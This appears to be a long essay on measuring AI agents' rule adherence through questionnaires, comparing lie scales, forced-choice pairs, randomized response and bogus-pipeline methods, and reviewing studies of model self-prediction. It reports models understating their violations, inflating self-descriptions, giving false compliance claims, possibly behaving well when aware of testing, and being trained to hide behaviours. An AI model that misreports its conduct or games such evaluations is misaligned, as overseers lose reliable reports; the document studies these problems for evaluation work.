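Agent A looks safer until the evaluator adjusts for the fact that it reported only a tenth of its ordinary mistakes. The adjustment assumes that the agent understates its rule-breaking to the same degree, which is the old assumption behind every lie scale. That assumption could easily be wrong, because a developer may have trained a model to be frank about bugs in its code but not about leaks.

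A false answer also might not be a distortion, because a model may lack information about how often it makes a particular mistake. To check, the evaluator could ask each model to estimate the same error rate for a typical AI agent. A model that estimates 8% for other agents and 1% for itself treats the mistake as common but itself as an exception, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect when people do it. If both estimates are 1%, the model probably just underestimates how common the mistake is. The evaluator could also show the model a log of its own run that contains the mistake and ask whether it finished every step. If it still answers yes with that information in front of it, it has either misread the log or misreported it.

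Before trusting lie items, an evaluator could try them on two models that differ only in candour. Developers could train a copy of a model to exaggerate its reliability, and check in the logs that its conduct had not changed. The two models should then score differently on the lie items, but the adjusted forecasts of their conduct should be about the same. Evaluators would have to repeat the test with new items whenever models stopped making the mistakes covered by the old ones, since an agent that never reports unfinished steps as finished can truthfully say so.

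## Question formats that make distortion harder

Lie items detect a distorted answer only after a model has given it. Psychologists have also tried to prevent distortion, either by offering people no obviously better answer or by changing the consequences of answering honestly. The best-known method of the first kind is forced choice, in which respondents choose between statements instead of rating each one.

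An applicant who rates "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" separately can claim both in full. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the applicant must choose which of the two describes them better. Okada and colleagues paired these statements in a questionnaire they built for language models. Both score 9.00 on a social desirability scale from 1 to 9, so wanting to look good doesn't help anyone decide between them. The format fails if one statement is much more desirable than the other. Anyone hoping to impress will pick "Treat all people equally" over "Don't see things through", which scores 1.52.

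### Why counting choices misleads

The obvious way to score a forced-choice questionnaire, giving a trait points whenever the respondent prefers its statement, leaves every respondent with the same total. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives an example in which a respondent reads four statements, about relaxing, attention to detail, working with others and high standards, and marks the ones most and least like them. The "most" statement earns its trait two points, the "least" earns none, and the other two earn one each, so the points add up to four whatever the respondent chooses. Psychologists call such trait scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits are strongest, but not whether that person has more of a trait than somebody else.

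Suppose a company asks two agents whether they are better at keeping records confidential or at reporting unfinished work honestly. The figures are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps records confidential | 95% of cases | 70% of cases |
| Reports unfinished work honestly | 99% of cases | 50% of cases |
| Statement it truthfully chooses | Honest reporting | Confidentiality |
| Points for confidentiality | 0 | 1 |

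Agent B gets the higher score for confidentiality although it leaks six times as often, and neither agent has distorted anything.

Counting distorts correlations as well. Because the total is fixed, the covariances between the traits and any outside measure of conduct must add up to zero. If one trait predicts careful conduct, at least one other will appear to predict careless conduct, whether or not it really does. The traits also seem to oppose each other. With k traits of equal variance, the average correlation between them is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five traits and about −0.03 for 30. *It's All Relative*, which compared forced-choice and rating versions of personality tests in 49 samples, found lower correlations between traits in the forced-choice versions, though the size of the problem varied considerably.

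### Recovering comparable scores

Thurstonian item response theory replaces counting with a model of how people choose. It builds on the work of Louis Thurstone, who in the 1920s described a comparison as a contest between two noisy impressions. Each statement appeals to a respondent according to their level of the trait behind it, plus some noise, and the respondent picks whichever appeals more. If a and b are the respondent's levels on the two traits, in standard deviations from the average, the chance of choosing the first statement is

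P = Φ((λ₁a − λ₂b − γ) / √(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²))

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage, each λ measures how strongly a statement reflects its trait, and γ accounts for one statement being generally more popular than the other.

The table shows how likely each of two respondents is to choose "Treat all people equally" over a statement about conscientiousness. One respondent is a standard deviation above average on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the other is a standard deviation below average on both. The calculation sets γ to zero and uses invented values of λ.

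| Other statement | λ₁ and λ₂ | High on both traits | Low on both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks successfully | 0.65 and 0.65 | 50% | 50% |
| Complete tasks successfully | 0.8 and 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| Don't see things through | 0.8 and −0.5 | 89% | 11% |

When the two statements reflect their traits equally strongly, these very different people answer alike, and no scoring method can separate them on that pair. A pair gives some information about overall level when one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other. The software combines this information across many pairs by finding the trait levels that make all of a respondent's choices most probable, and it can also account for how the traits usually go together. This puts scores on a common scale, so an employer can compare applicants.

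The pair with "Don't see things through" separates the two people far better, but it has an obvious flattering answer. The pairs that reveal most about overall level are also the easiest to fake, so a designer has to trade information about level against resistance to faking.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that scores from this model are free of the problems of ipsative data. But in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated respondents with known true scores and found that the problems partly remain if a questionnaire contains only pairs without an obviously better answer. Even with 30 traits, 1,000 respondents and realistic statements, the 95% range around an average person's score covered 63% of the population. Evidence from real tests is also mixed. Schulte and colleagues cite one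 questionnaire whose Thurstonian scores did not predict job performance at all, while a simple count of the same answers correlated 0.38 with it.

An evaluator of AI models may also have too few respondents for the software to estimate every λ well from their answers. The simulations used between 100 and 1,000 respondents, and reliability fell in some conditions when there were only 100. Someone comparing 25 models has 25 respondents, unless repeated runs or personas can count as additional ones.

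Forced choice is therefore better for identifying which of its rules an agent is most likely to break than for judging which of two agents is more careful.

### How far the format stops people from faking

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes settings with those in high-stakes settings, such as hiring. Overall, scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high. The format resisted faking best when the statements matched in desirability and when the scoring allowed comparison between people. Scores rose more on traits that mattered for the job.

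*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) made a stricter comparison, using only studies that had matched versions of a test in both formats, and found a smaller benefit from forced choice. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and ratings by 0.75. On the traits most desirable in the context, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. By these figures, forced choice removes somewhat less than half of the inflation.

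The type of study probably explains some of the gap between 0.06 and 0.41. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that people fake more in experiments than in real hiring. Test design also made a large difference. Faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative tests, where everyone's scores add up to the same total, compared with 0.49 on tests that loosen this constraint.

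An average across traits can also hide faking, because someone who has to choose between statements can raise one trait by lowering another. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern among 652 online workers. Those instructed to answer as an ideal employee raised their ratings by an average of 0.81 standard deviations across 15 traits, and their forced-choice scores by less than 0.3. But on the forced-choice test, their cooperativeness scores rose by 0.67 while their scores for sensitivity to others fell by 0.20. A questionnaire about rule-keeping measures the trait a faker would choose to raise, so Speer and colleagues' figure of 0.61 is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect than an average over all traits.

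The evidence is divided on whether the lower inflation in forced-choice scores improves prediction. Speer and colleagues found that ratings and forced choice predicted outcomes about equally well overall, and that forced choice did better when people faked. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, faked ratings had an average correlation of 0.15 with outcomes such as grades and conduct at work. For faked forced-choice scores, the average was 0.09 or 0.14, depending on how strictly the researchers had matched the statements. These differences could easily be due to chance, and participants reported most of the outcomes themselves.

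The faked ratings kept their validity even though they correlated only 0.32 with the same people's honest ratings, and so no longer measured much of the original traits. When the researchers removed what all 15 scales had in common, the validity of the faked ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.01. Faking seems to have made the test measure something else with some predictive value, perhaps how well people understand what employers want. The meta-analysis deserves more weight than one experiment, but an evaluator can't assume that a questionnaire predicts conduct better just because it is harder to inflate.

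*Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (2024) reports simulations in which forced-choice and Likert items gave increasingly similar information about traits as questionnaires grew longer, provided that the forced-choice pairs mixed statements for and against a trait. If so, the pairs that make the scores comparable may also bring back the desirability bias that the forced-choice format was supposed to remove.

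### Nine models told to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues tested the format on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They started with 98 statements from a public Big Five inventory and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each one was on a nine-point scale. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated 0.95 with people's. An optimisation program then picked 30 pairs, each combining statements about two different traits. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

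Each model played 50 personas. The researchers drew the personas' trait levels at random, with traits correlated as they are in people, and described each persona to the model in phrases such as "very" or "a bit" organised. In every persona, the model responded to the same 60 statements in two formats, as separate ratings and as 30 pairs. It completed each format twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to give a really good impression. For the pairs, it used a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" through "about the same" to "right much more accurate".

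Nine models and five traits gave 45 possible shifts in each format. On the ratings, all 45 went in the flattering direction and were statistically significant. On the matched pairs, only four were significant, although some models still shifted by a worrying amount. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on the ratings as similar in size to those of people told to fake their answers. That comparison is loose, because they divided the average shift by how much it varied between personas, so a small shift counts as a large effect if it is nearly the same for every persona.

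A questionnaire could also resist faking by giving every persona similar scores, so Okada and colleagues checked whether scores from the honest condition still tracked the assigned trait levels. Ratings often tracked them better than matched pairs did, though most of the correlations for matched pairs were 0.50 or more. At 0.50, a persona in the top half on a trait has a 67% chance of scoring in the top half. This comparison may understate how well matched pairs track traits, since 30 choices provide fewer answers than 60 ratings. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings when a model has no reason to present itself well, and matched pairs for audits and safety surveys.

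The pairs seem to resist distortion partly because they barely measure how attractive a respondent's traits are overall. In 18 of the 30, both statements describe the high end of a trait or both describe the low end. The other 12 mix high and low, but they all involve neuroticism, where the low end is the attractive one, so their statements are also either both attractive or both unattractive. A respondent who moves every trait towards the attractive end by the same amount leaves the differences within pairs almost unchanged, which barely affects the scores. This helps against faking, but a model that really was better on every trait would be almost as hard to detect. On a questionnaire about norms built in this way, an agent that keeps every rule could get much the same profile as one that breaks them all.

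Comparing a model's answers under honest and flattering instructions also misses any inflation present in both. If training leads a model to describe itself too favorably even when a prompt asks for honesty, that inflation cancels out in the comparison.

The result is even weaker evidence about conduct. The "true" profile in this study is a description in the prompt. A model reads that it is very organised and then reports that it is, so a perfect correlation would show only that the questionnaire had preserved what the prompt supplied. The study gave the personas no tasks in which to behave in an organised way. When Han and colleagues gave models a personality, the models' self-ratings changed far more than their behaviour did, so a questionnaire could recover every persona exactly and still be useless for predicting how an agent handles a customer file.

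### Letting a model say "it depends"

Making a model choose creates a problem of its own, because the model may have no settled preference to report. In *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of forced choice in 24 models. They asked each model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, covering every pair from a set of 16. The models then chose actions in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action served some of the values over others. For each model, the researchers ranked the values once by its answers and once by its actions, then correlated the two rankings.

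The researchers repeated the exercise with different answer options. In some versions, models could reply that the two sides were equal or that it depended. The rankings excluded those replies.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher, for example up from about 0.2 to 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B |
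| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

When allowed to answer neutrally, models did so on at least 48% of the questions about values, and some did so on all of them. A forced choice between abstract values therefore often records a preference the model would not otherwise have expressed. With neutral answers excluded, the models' stated rankings predicted their choices in the dilemmas better. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, many models took a side so rarely that their rankings were based on very few answers.

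When only the questions about values allowed a neutral answer, more capable models' stated rankings matched their choices more closely, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score. Telling a model to follow its own stated ranking did not reliably improve the match, and made it worse in the Claude models.

The choices in this study are again text, and the correlations are again within a model. But the study does show that any single figure for how well a model's stated values match its choices depends partly on the answer options offered. Changing the format moved Llama's figure from a level that would make a questionnaire nearly useless to one that few tests of people ever reach.

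Okada and colleagues' scale, with "about the same" in the middle, partly avoids the problem. But a model can also make itself look good by staying neutral, since "it depends" is a safe answer to almost any question about values. Tool logs could help distinguish caution from evasion. If a model answers that its handling of customer records depends on the situation, its violation rate should differ between situations, and it should be able to identify those where the rate is higher.

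An agent at work can also sometimes abstain, by stopping to ask the user. The evaluator should count asking as conduct, because leaving those runs out, as Mahajan and colleagues did with neutral picks, would discard some of the agent's best behaviour.

### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

Other methods leave the question alone and make it safer to answer. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each person a spinner that only they can see. Suppose a shop wants to know how many of its 1,000 staff have taken stock home. The spinner lands on "I have taken stock home" with probability p = 0.75 and on "I have never taken stock home" otherwise. Each person says only whether the statement it landed on is true of them. If s is the share who say yes, the estimated share who have taken stock is

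(p − 1 + s) / (2p − 1)

If 400 people say yes, the estimate is (0.75 − 1 + 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.30, or 30% of the staff. A yes doesn't show that a particular person has taken stock, because only about 225 of those 400 have. The other 175 said yes because their spinner landed on the second statement.

The privacy a spinner gives respondents makes the estimate less precise. When half the population belongs to the sensitive group, a spinner set at 0.75 needs about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. The spinner can still give a more accurate estimate when some people would lie if asked directly. In Warner's example of 1,000 respondents, 60% belong to the group and a tenth of them deny it when asked directly, so the direct estimate is six percentage points too low. A spinner set at 0.7 cuts the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, to 40% of what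 direct questions give, provided everyone using the spinner tells the truth. Warner left that assumption for later experiments to test.

List experiments protect respondents in a similar way. The researcher gives half of them four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports how many are true of them, but not which. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people must have counted the sensitive statement. This method is also noisy. With 500 people in each half and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 42%.

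Both methods rely on people being reluctant to reveal something discreditable to a stranger and trusting that the stranger can't work it out. A language model has no private life to protect in this sense. It also can't easily keep a secret, because the evaluator can read any random number it picks in writing and has the log of any tool call it makes to get one.

Repetition would also defeat the spinner. An evaluator can ask one model the same question 400 times in separate conversations. With p at 0.75, a model whose true answer is always yes will say yes about 300 times, while one whose true answer is always no will say yes about 100 times. The evaluator therefore learns what the method was meant to hide. Asking 400 different models once each would keep each model's true answer hidden, but a buyer wants to know about one model.

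Indirect questions might still reduce distortion even if a model fears nothing. Training may have made the model unlikely to write a sentence such as "I would send the records", whoever is reading. If its flattering answers come from an aversion to certain wordings, it might answer more accurately when it can say that three out of five statements apply to it, or say yes to a statement without naming it. This is speculation, and at least one list experiment on models has given a null result. Models can also miscount, and a model that writes out its reasoning may go through the statements one by one, which turns the list back into a direct question.

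### Warnings and the bogus pipeline

Warnings tell respondents that the tester can detect false answers and will act on them. They rely on respondents' fear of losing what they hoped to gain. Huber and colleagues offered one group a chance of a $10 bonus for having traits that employers want, but warned that false answers could disqualify them. This group's ratings were only 0.13 standard deviations higher than those of people told to be honest. The warning may have worked, or the bonus may have been too small to lie for. McGee and McGee offered a larger bonus, and people who stood to lose their chance of it by changing their answers distorted them less. In some studies, warnings also made personality scores depend partly on intelligence.

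A warning can threaten a model only if the model prefers some outcomes of the assessment, such as staying in use, to others. A model without such a preference may still switch to a more modest style after a warning. An evaluator could check for this by replacing the warning with a plain request for modest forecasts in some runs. If both lower the model's self-assessment by the same amount, the threat had no additional effect. The warning, like the questions, should stay out of the conversation in which the agent does its work.

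In the bogus pipeline, a method the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971, the tester claims to have a machine that can detect people's real attitudes. They attached participants to an impressive device that supposedly did this by measuring tiny muscle responses, and made it seem to detect attitudes that participants had revealed on an earlier questionnaire. Participants then had to guess what the machine would show about them on more sensitive subjects. Most people would rather admit to an ugly attitude than be shown to be lying or wrong about their own minds. Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled two decades of these experiments in 1993 and found that the method reliably made answers less flattering.

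An evaluator could tell a model that researchers are reading its internal activations while it answers. The claim would be partly true, since researchers can detect some things that way. But the method works only if the model believes the claim and minds being exposed, and there is little reason to assume either. A bluff would also become less effective once researchers published it, because descriptions of it would appear in later models' training data.

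Tool logs record what an AI agent actually did, so evaluators don't need to bluff. They could copy Jones and Sigall's demonstration by showing a model several of its own logged mistakes before asking how often it would break a rule. If its forecasts then improve, the model may simply have learned something about itself from the logs, rather than become more candid. That is just as useful to an evaluator who wants accurate forecasts, as long as the improvement extends to rules and situations the logs did not cover.

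### A test against tool logs

Okada and colleagues showed that matched pairs make it harder for models to inflate their scores, and Mahajan and colleagues showed that answer options affect how well models' stated values match their hypothetical choices. Neither team recorded what the same models did with tools, so their results don't show whether a format that resists distortion predicts conduct better than plain ratings.

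To test whether forced-choice questions predict conduct better than ratings, an evaluator could have models answer about the same rules in both formats and then count their violations as agents. The models' answers should affect whether they are selected. If the ratings poorly predict which models violate the rules more often and the forced-choice scores predict it well, inflation was hiding real differences. The forced-choice scores could still do worse than the ratings, even when inflation is heavy, because matched pairs reveal little about a model's overall adherence.

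A fairer test of forced choice would compare rules within each model. Five rules make ten pairs, and for each pair the evaluator asks the model which rule it is more likely to keep, then checks the tool logs to see which it broke less often. With 12 models, this gives 120 predictions. Guessing would be right half the time, so a success rate of 65% would look convincing. But the same rules may be hard for most agents, in which case any model's answers would predict any other model's conduct. The evaluator should therefore also predict each agent's violations from the choices of the other 11 models. If those predictions do equally well, the questionnaire measures which rules are hard for agents in general, and a model's answers add nothing specific to that model.

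## Does a model know how it will act?

A better question format can help only if the respondent has an accurate answer to give. People often don't have one, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

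Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with general theories of why anyone would act that way. A shopper asked about a choice of stockings cites the finer knit because that is a sensible reason to choose them. An outsider with the same theories would give the same explanation, so asking the person who acted adds little.

An AI model may base its answers about its own conduct on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Those answers could be sincere and even roughly right, but they would describe another model equally well, so they couldn't help a buyer choose between the two.

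### Models that predict their own replies

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They asked models to predict a property of their reply to a prompt without writing the reply, such as its second character or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. If the examples held all the useful information, both models should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

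On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples did not eliminate the difference. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies. Its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%), although they had not retrained it on questions about itself.

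Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its reply internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed on longer replies. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and an agent's run is usually far longer than a film review. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared on a question close to norm adherence, whether Llama would change its answer when challenged with questions such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

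Researchers disagree about how far the advantage extends. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports no sign of introspection about grammar after controlling for how similar two models' internal predictions are. Without that control, a model can seem to have special access to itself when it is only good at predicting models like itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family, even when the other model was stronger.

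Models seem to forecast their refusals very well. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in new conversations. The forecasts' accuracy ranged from 80.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 95.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), but fell to 56% to 79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time.

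These forecasts may not require self-knowledge. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, and the models refused 0.3% of those at the middle level and 57% at the next level up. If they also complied with everything milder and refused everything worse, someone who knew only the levels and predicted refusal for the top two would be right about 93% of the time, compared with the four models' average of 89%.

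### Models that describe what training did to them

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe tendencies they have learned from examples. The researchers trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, without naming the behaviour. A model trained this way could state, "The code I write is insecure," according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

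Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with a very small adjustment to a single layer of each model. A model trained to take risky bets described itself correctly in all of its answers, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. Adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity had almost the same effect as the training. But the patterns for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. A model that accurately reports its risk-taking may therefore still misreport whether it writes insecure code.

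A model's self-description can also change back after retraining. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations too. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies for harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves, both from 0 to 1.

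| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, including the originals, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with harmfulness. That is far higher than most correlations between models' answers and their conduct, but these versions differed far more than the models a buyer would normally compare. The self-ratings were least useful for checking whether retraining had worked. After retraining on correct trivia, the models' self-ratings fell by more than three quarters, while their harmfulness fell by only about two fifths. The largest model's harmfulness returned almost to its original level, but the two smaller models remained more harmful than their self-ratings suggested.

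A general picture of AI assistants can't explain why a model rates itself as harmful only after harmful training. But the training might make a model describe everything more negatively, including itself. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining themselves. It would help to ask the same models how harmful a typical AI assistant is. If that rating rose as much as the self-rating, the model would not be reporting anything specific to itself.

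Developers can also train models to report such tendencies better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had each given a worrying behaviour and trained not to admit it. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

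The add-on worked less well on behaviours the model already had when the add-on's training began. In two such cases, the model mentioned the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers. When the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards, it mentioned them in 22% and 26%. A buyer mostly wants to know about the behaviours a model already had at its release.

### Nine evaluations and a question about AI agents in general

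The studies of trained-in tendencies don't show whether an ordinary model knows how often it will break a rule. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this directly by asking models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations.

Four of the evaluations measured replies to single questions or short exchanges: bias between demographic groups, accuracy on exam questions, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and choosing a wrong exam answer that earns more points. A fifth measured lying under pressure. Others put models under escalating pressure to use a forbidden tool, or in scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. Two more measures, the number of forbidden booking changes and the number of customers passed to a human, came from a simulated airline's customer service agent, which had to follow a policy of about 1,300 words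 while a customer pressed for something forbidden.

The 12 model entries came from six companies. Six were smaller models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, such as exam subjects or airline tasks, and measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each one. The model then predicted those rates. Its score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions, so a high score meant that it tended to predict higher rates where it showed the behaviour more often. A model that gave the same answer for every condition scored zero. The researchers excluded cases where a model's conduct was too noisy or too uniform to predict, and they wrote down their main claims before scoring a held-out set of conditions.

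These correlations are within a model, so they show whether an agent can point to its own weak spots, not which agent behaves better.

The most important control asked the model to predict the conduct of "capable AI agents in general" instead of its own, and kept the rest of the task the same. Suppose all assistants give in to users more often on philosophy than on arithmetic. A model that knows this will predict its own conduct fairly well, and any other model's too. A correlation between self-report and conduct therefore doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge unless it exceeds the correlation for the generic question. Most earlier studies of models' self-reports lacked this comparison.

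Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If a model's conduct correlates at r with the average conduct of the other models, and measurement noise would limit a perfect predictor to a correlation of c, the share specific to that model is

1 − (r / c)²

With r at 0.7 and c at 0.9, the share is 40%. For exam accuracy it was only about 4%, because the models found the same subjects hard, so failing to show self-knowledge there is weak evidence that a model lacks it. For forbidden airline changes it was about 97%, so a model with self-knowledge had ample opportunity to show it.

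### Whose conduct do the answers describe?

Models predicted their own actions almost no better than chance when they had only a description of the situation. More information improved their predictions, but it improved outsiders' predictions at least as much.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
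| Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by another model | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

With a correlation of 0.24, a condition in the top half of a model's forecasts has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for its conduct. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so asking about agents in general was about as good as asking the model about itself. The two questions also differed in more than their subject, so the researchers reran the comparison on the smaller models with matched wording and no "you" in the surrounding description. The correlations were then 0.37 for questions about the model itself and 0.38 for questions about agents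 in general.

Other models' averaged answers correlated more strongly with a model's conduct than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.27), but averaging explains much of the difference. A single other model's answers correlated 0.25 with the target's conduct. If ten such sets of answers correlate about 0.45 with each other, averaging them cancels enough noise to raise 0.25 to 0.35. It is fairer to compare the 0.27 with the 0.25, since each comes from one set of answers. If models had much self-knowledge, the 0.27 would be clearly higher.

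The frontier models' self-reports from descriptions were only 0.02 more accurate on average than those of the smaller models. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible.

The airline agent's forbidden changes are the closest of the nine to an ordinary company rule. Self-reports correlated 0.01 with conduct when models saw a description of the task, and 0.11 when they saw the start of it. These correlations are discouraging, but each model had only seven conditions to predict, and models can't tell from the start of a task how hard the customer will press later.

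### Ignorance or denial

Low correlations could also mean that models can predict their conduct better than their answers show. When asked about using a forbidden tool under pressure, every model gave the same denial in every condition, which the scoring counts as a correlation of zero. Asking models which of two situations would make them more likely to use the tool raised the correlation to 0.21, so the direct question had missed some predictive information. But asking about AI agents in general gave 0.26, so that information may well also have been general knowledge about AI agents.

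Blandfort and Pawar tried harder to rule out the possibility that models were withholding what they knew about themselves. They ran a list experiment with the six smaller models on four evaluations. The resulting self-reports had an average correlation of 0.00 with observed conduct, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. They also tried asking in slang and adding that models misbehave all the time. Llama 4 Maverick's answers then had a correlation of 0.47 with its conduct on the forbidden-tool test, but other models kept denying that they would misbehave or gave noisy answers. If every model were hiding accurate knowledge of itself, at least one of these methods should have worked on more models.

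Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. The difference was nine points when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for agents in general, so they weren't just giving low numbers whenever the question was about them.

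Replacing "you" with "AI agents" in the question would remove much of the understatement without bringing the models' predictions closer to the true rate. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 percentage points for self-predictions and 27 for generic predictions. For choosing wrong exam answers to earn points, the models' self-predictions from descriptions were only two percentage points too low on average, while their generic predictions were 31 too high.

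The researchers made this comparison of levels after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the 13 claims they had fixed in advance. Nine of those claims held, one held partly and three failed. The researchers also acknowledge that some models may have recognised the evaluations as tests. Several frontier models never misbehaved on the agentic evaluations, which left no variation to predict. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models were well behaved or aware of being watched. They also couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

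### Why a model can describe its training but not its violation rate

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict their own behavior, using Binder and colleagues' method. The models became much better at predicting single replies, with Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rising from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its conduct across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, so learning to predict single replies barely helped it predict a rate. This helps explain why Blandfort and Pawar's results look so different from the earlier ones.

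They also trained the models to predict rates, such as how often each would answer "yes" to a certain kind of question. The models learned to predict these rates for new kinds of question, but the training also changed their behaviour. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but each round might change the behaviour further. The gains also did not carry over consistently to the main evaluations.

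The researchers suggest that a model computes something about its next reply while processing a prompt, so training can teach it to report that information. But a violation rate depends on what the model does over hundreds of different prompts, so no single computation contains it. This hypothesis also fits the failures on long replies.

Trained-in tendencies are also much simpler than rule-following. A model trained to take risky bets takes them in nearly every situation, and one word describes the change. If an agent breaks a rule far more often when the rule is in a document than when the user has stated it, the agent has no single tendency to report. To describe its conduct accurately, it would have to know how the location of the rule, the pressure to finish and the software around the model combine. So it might be useful for a developer to ask a model whether new training has made it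 reckless, even though the model couldn't predict how often it will send out customer records.

Training on more specific questions may help with part of this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The improvement carried over to a different test, in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and ask the model about its effect. An agent with this skill might be able to say whether it would still have sent a file if the user had repeated the data policy. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not say whether moving the stockings would have changed their choice. The paper doesn't claim that the models look inward to make these predictions, and an evaluator who wants only a forecast doesn't need them to.

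### Reports of what an agent has already done

An agent needs less self-knowledge to report on a finished task than to predict how it will act, because it can read the record of what it did. The report can still be wrong or dishonest, as Gemma 4 26B's false claims of compliance show.

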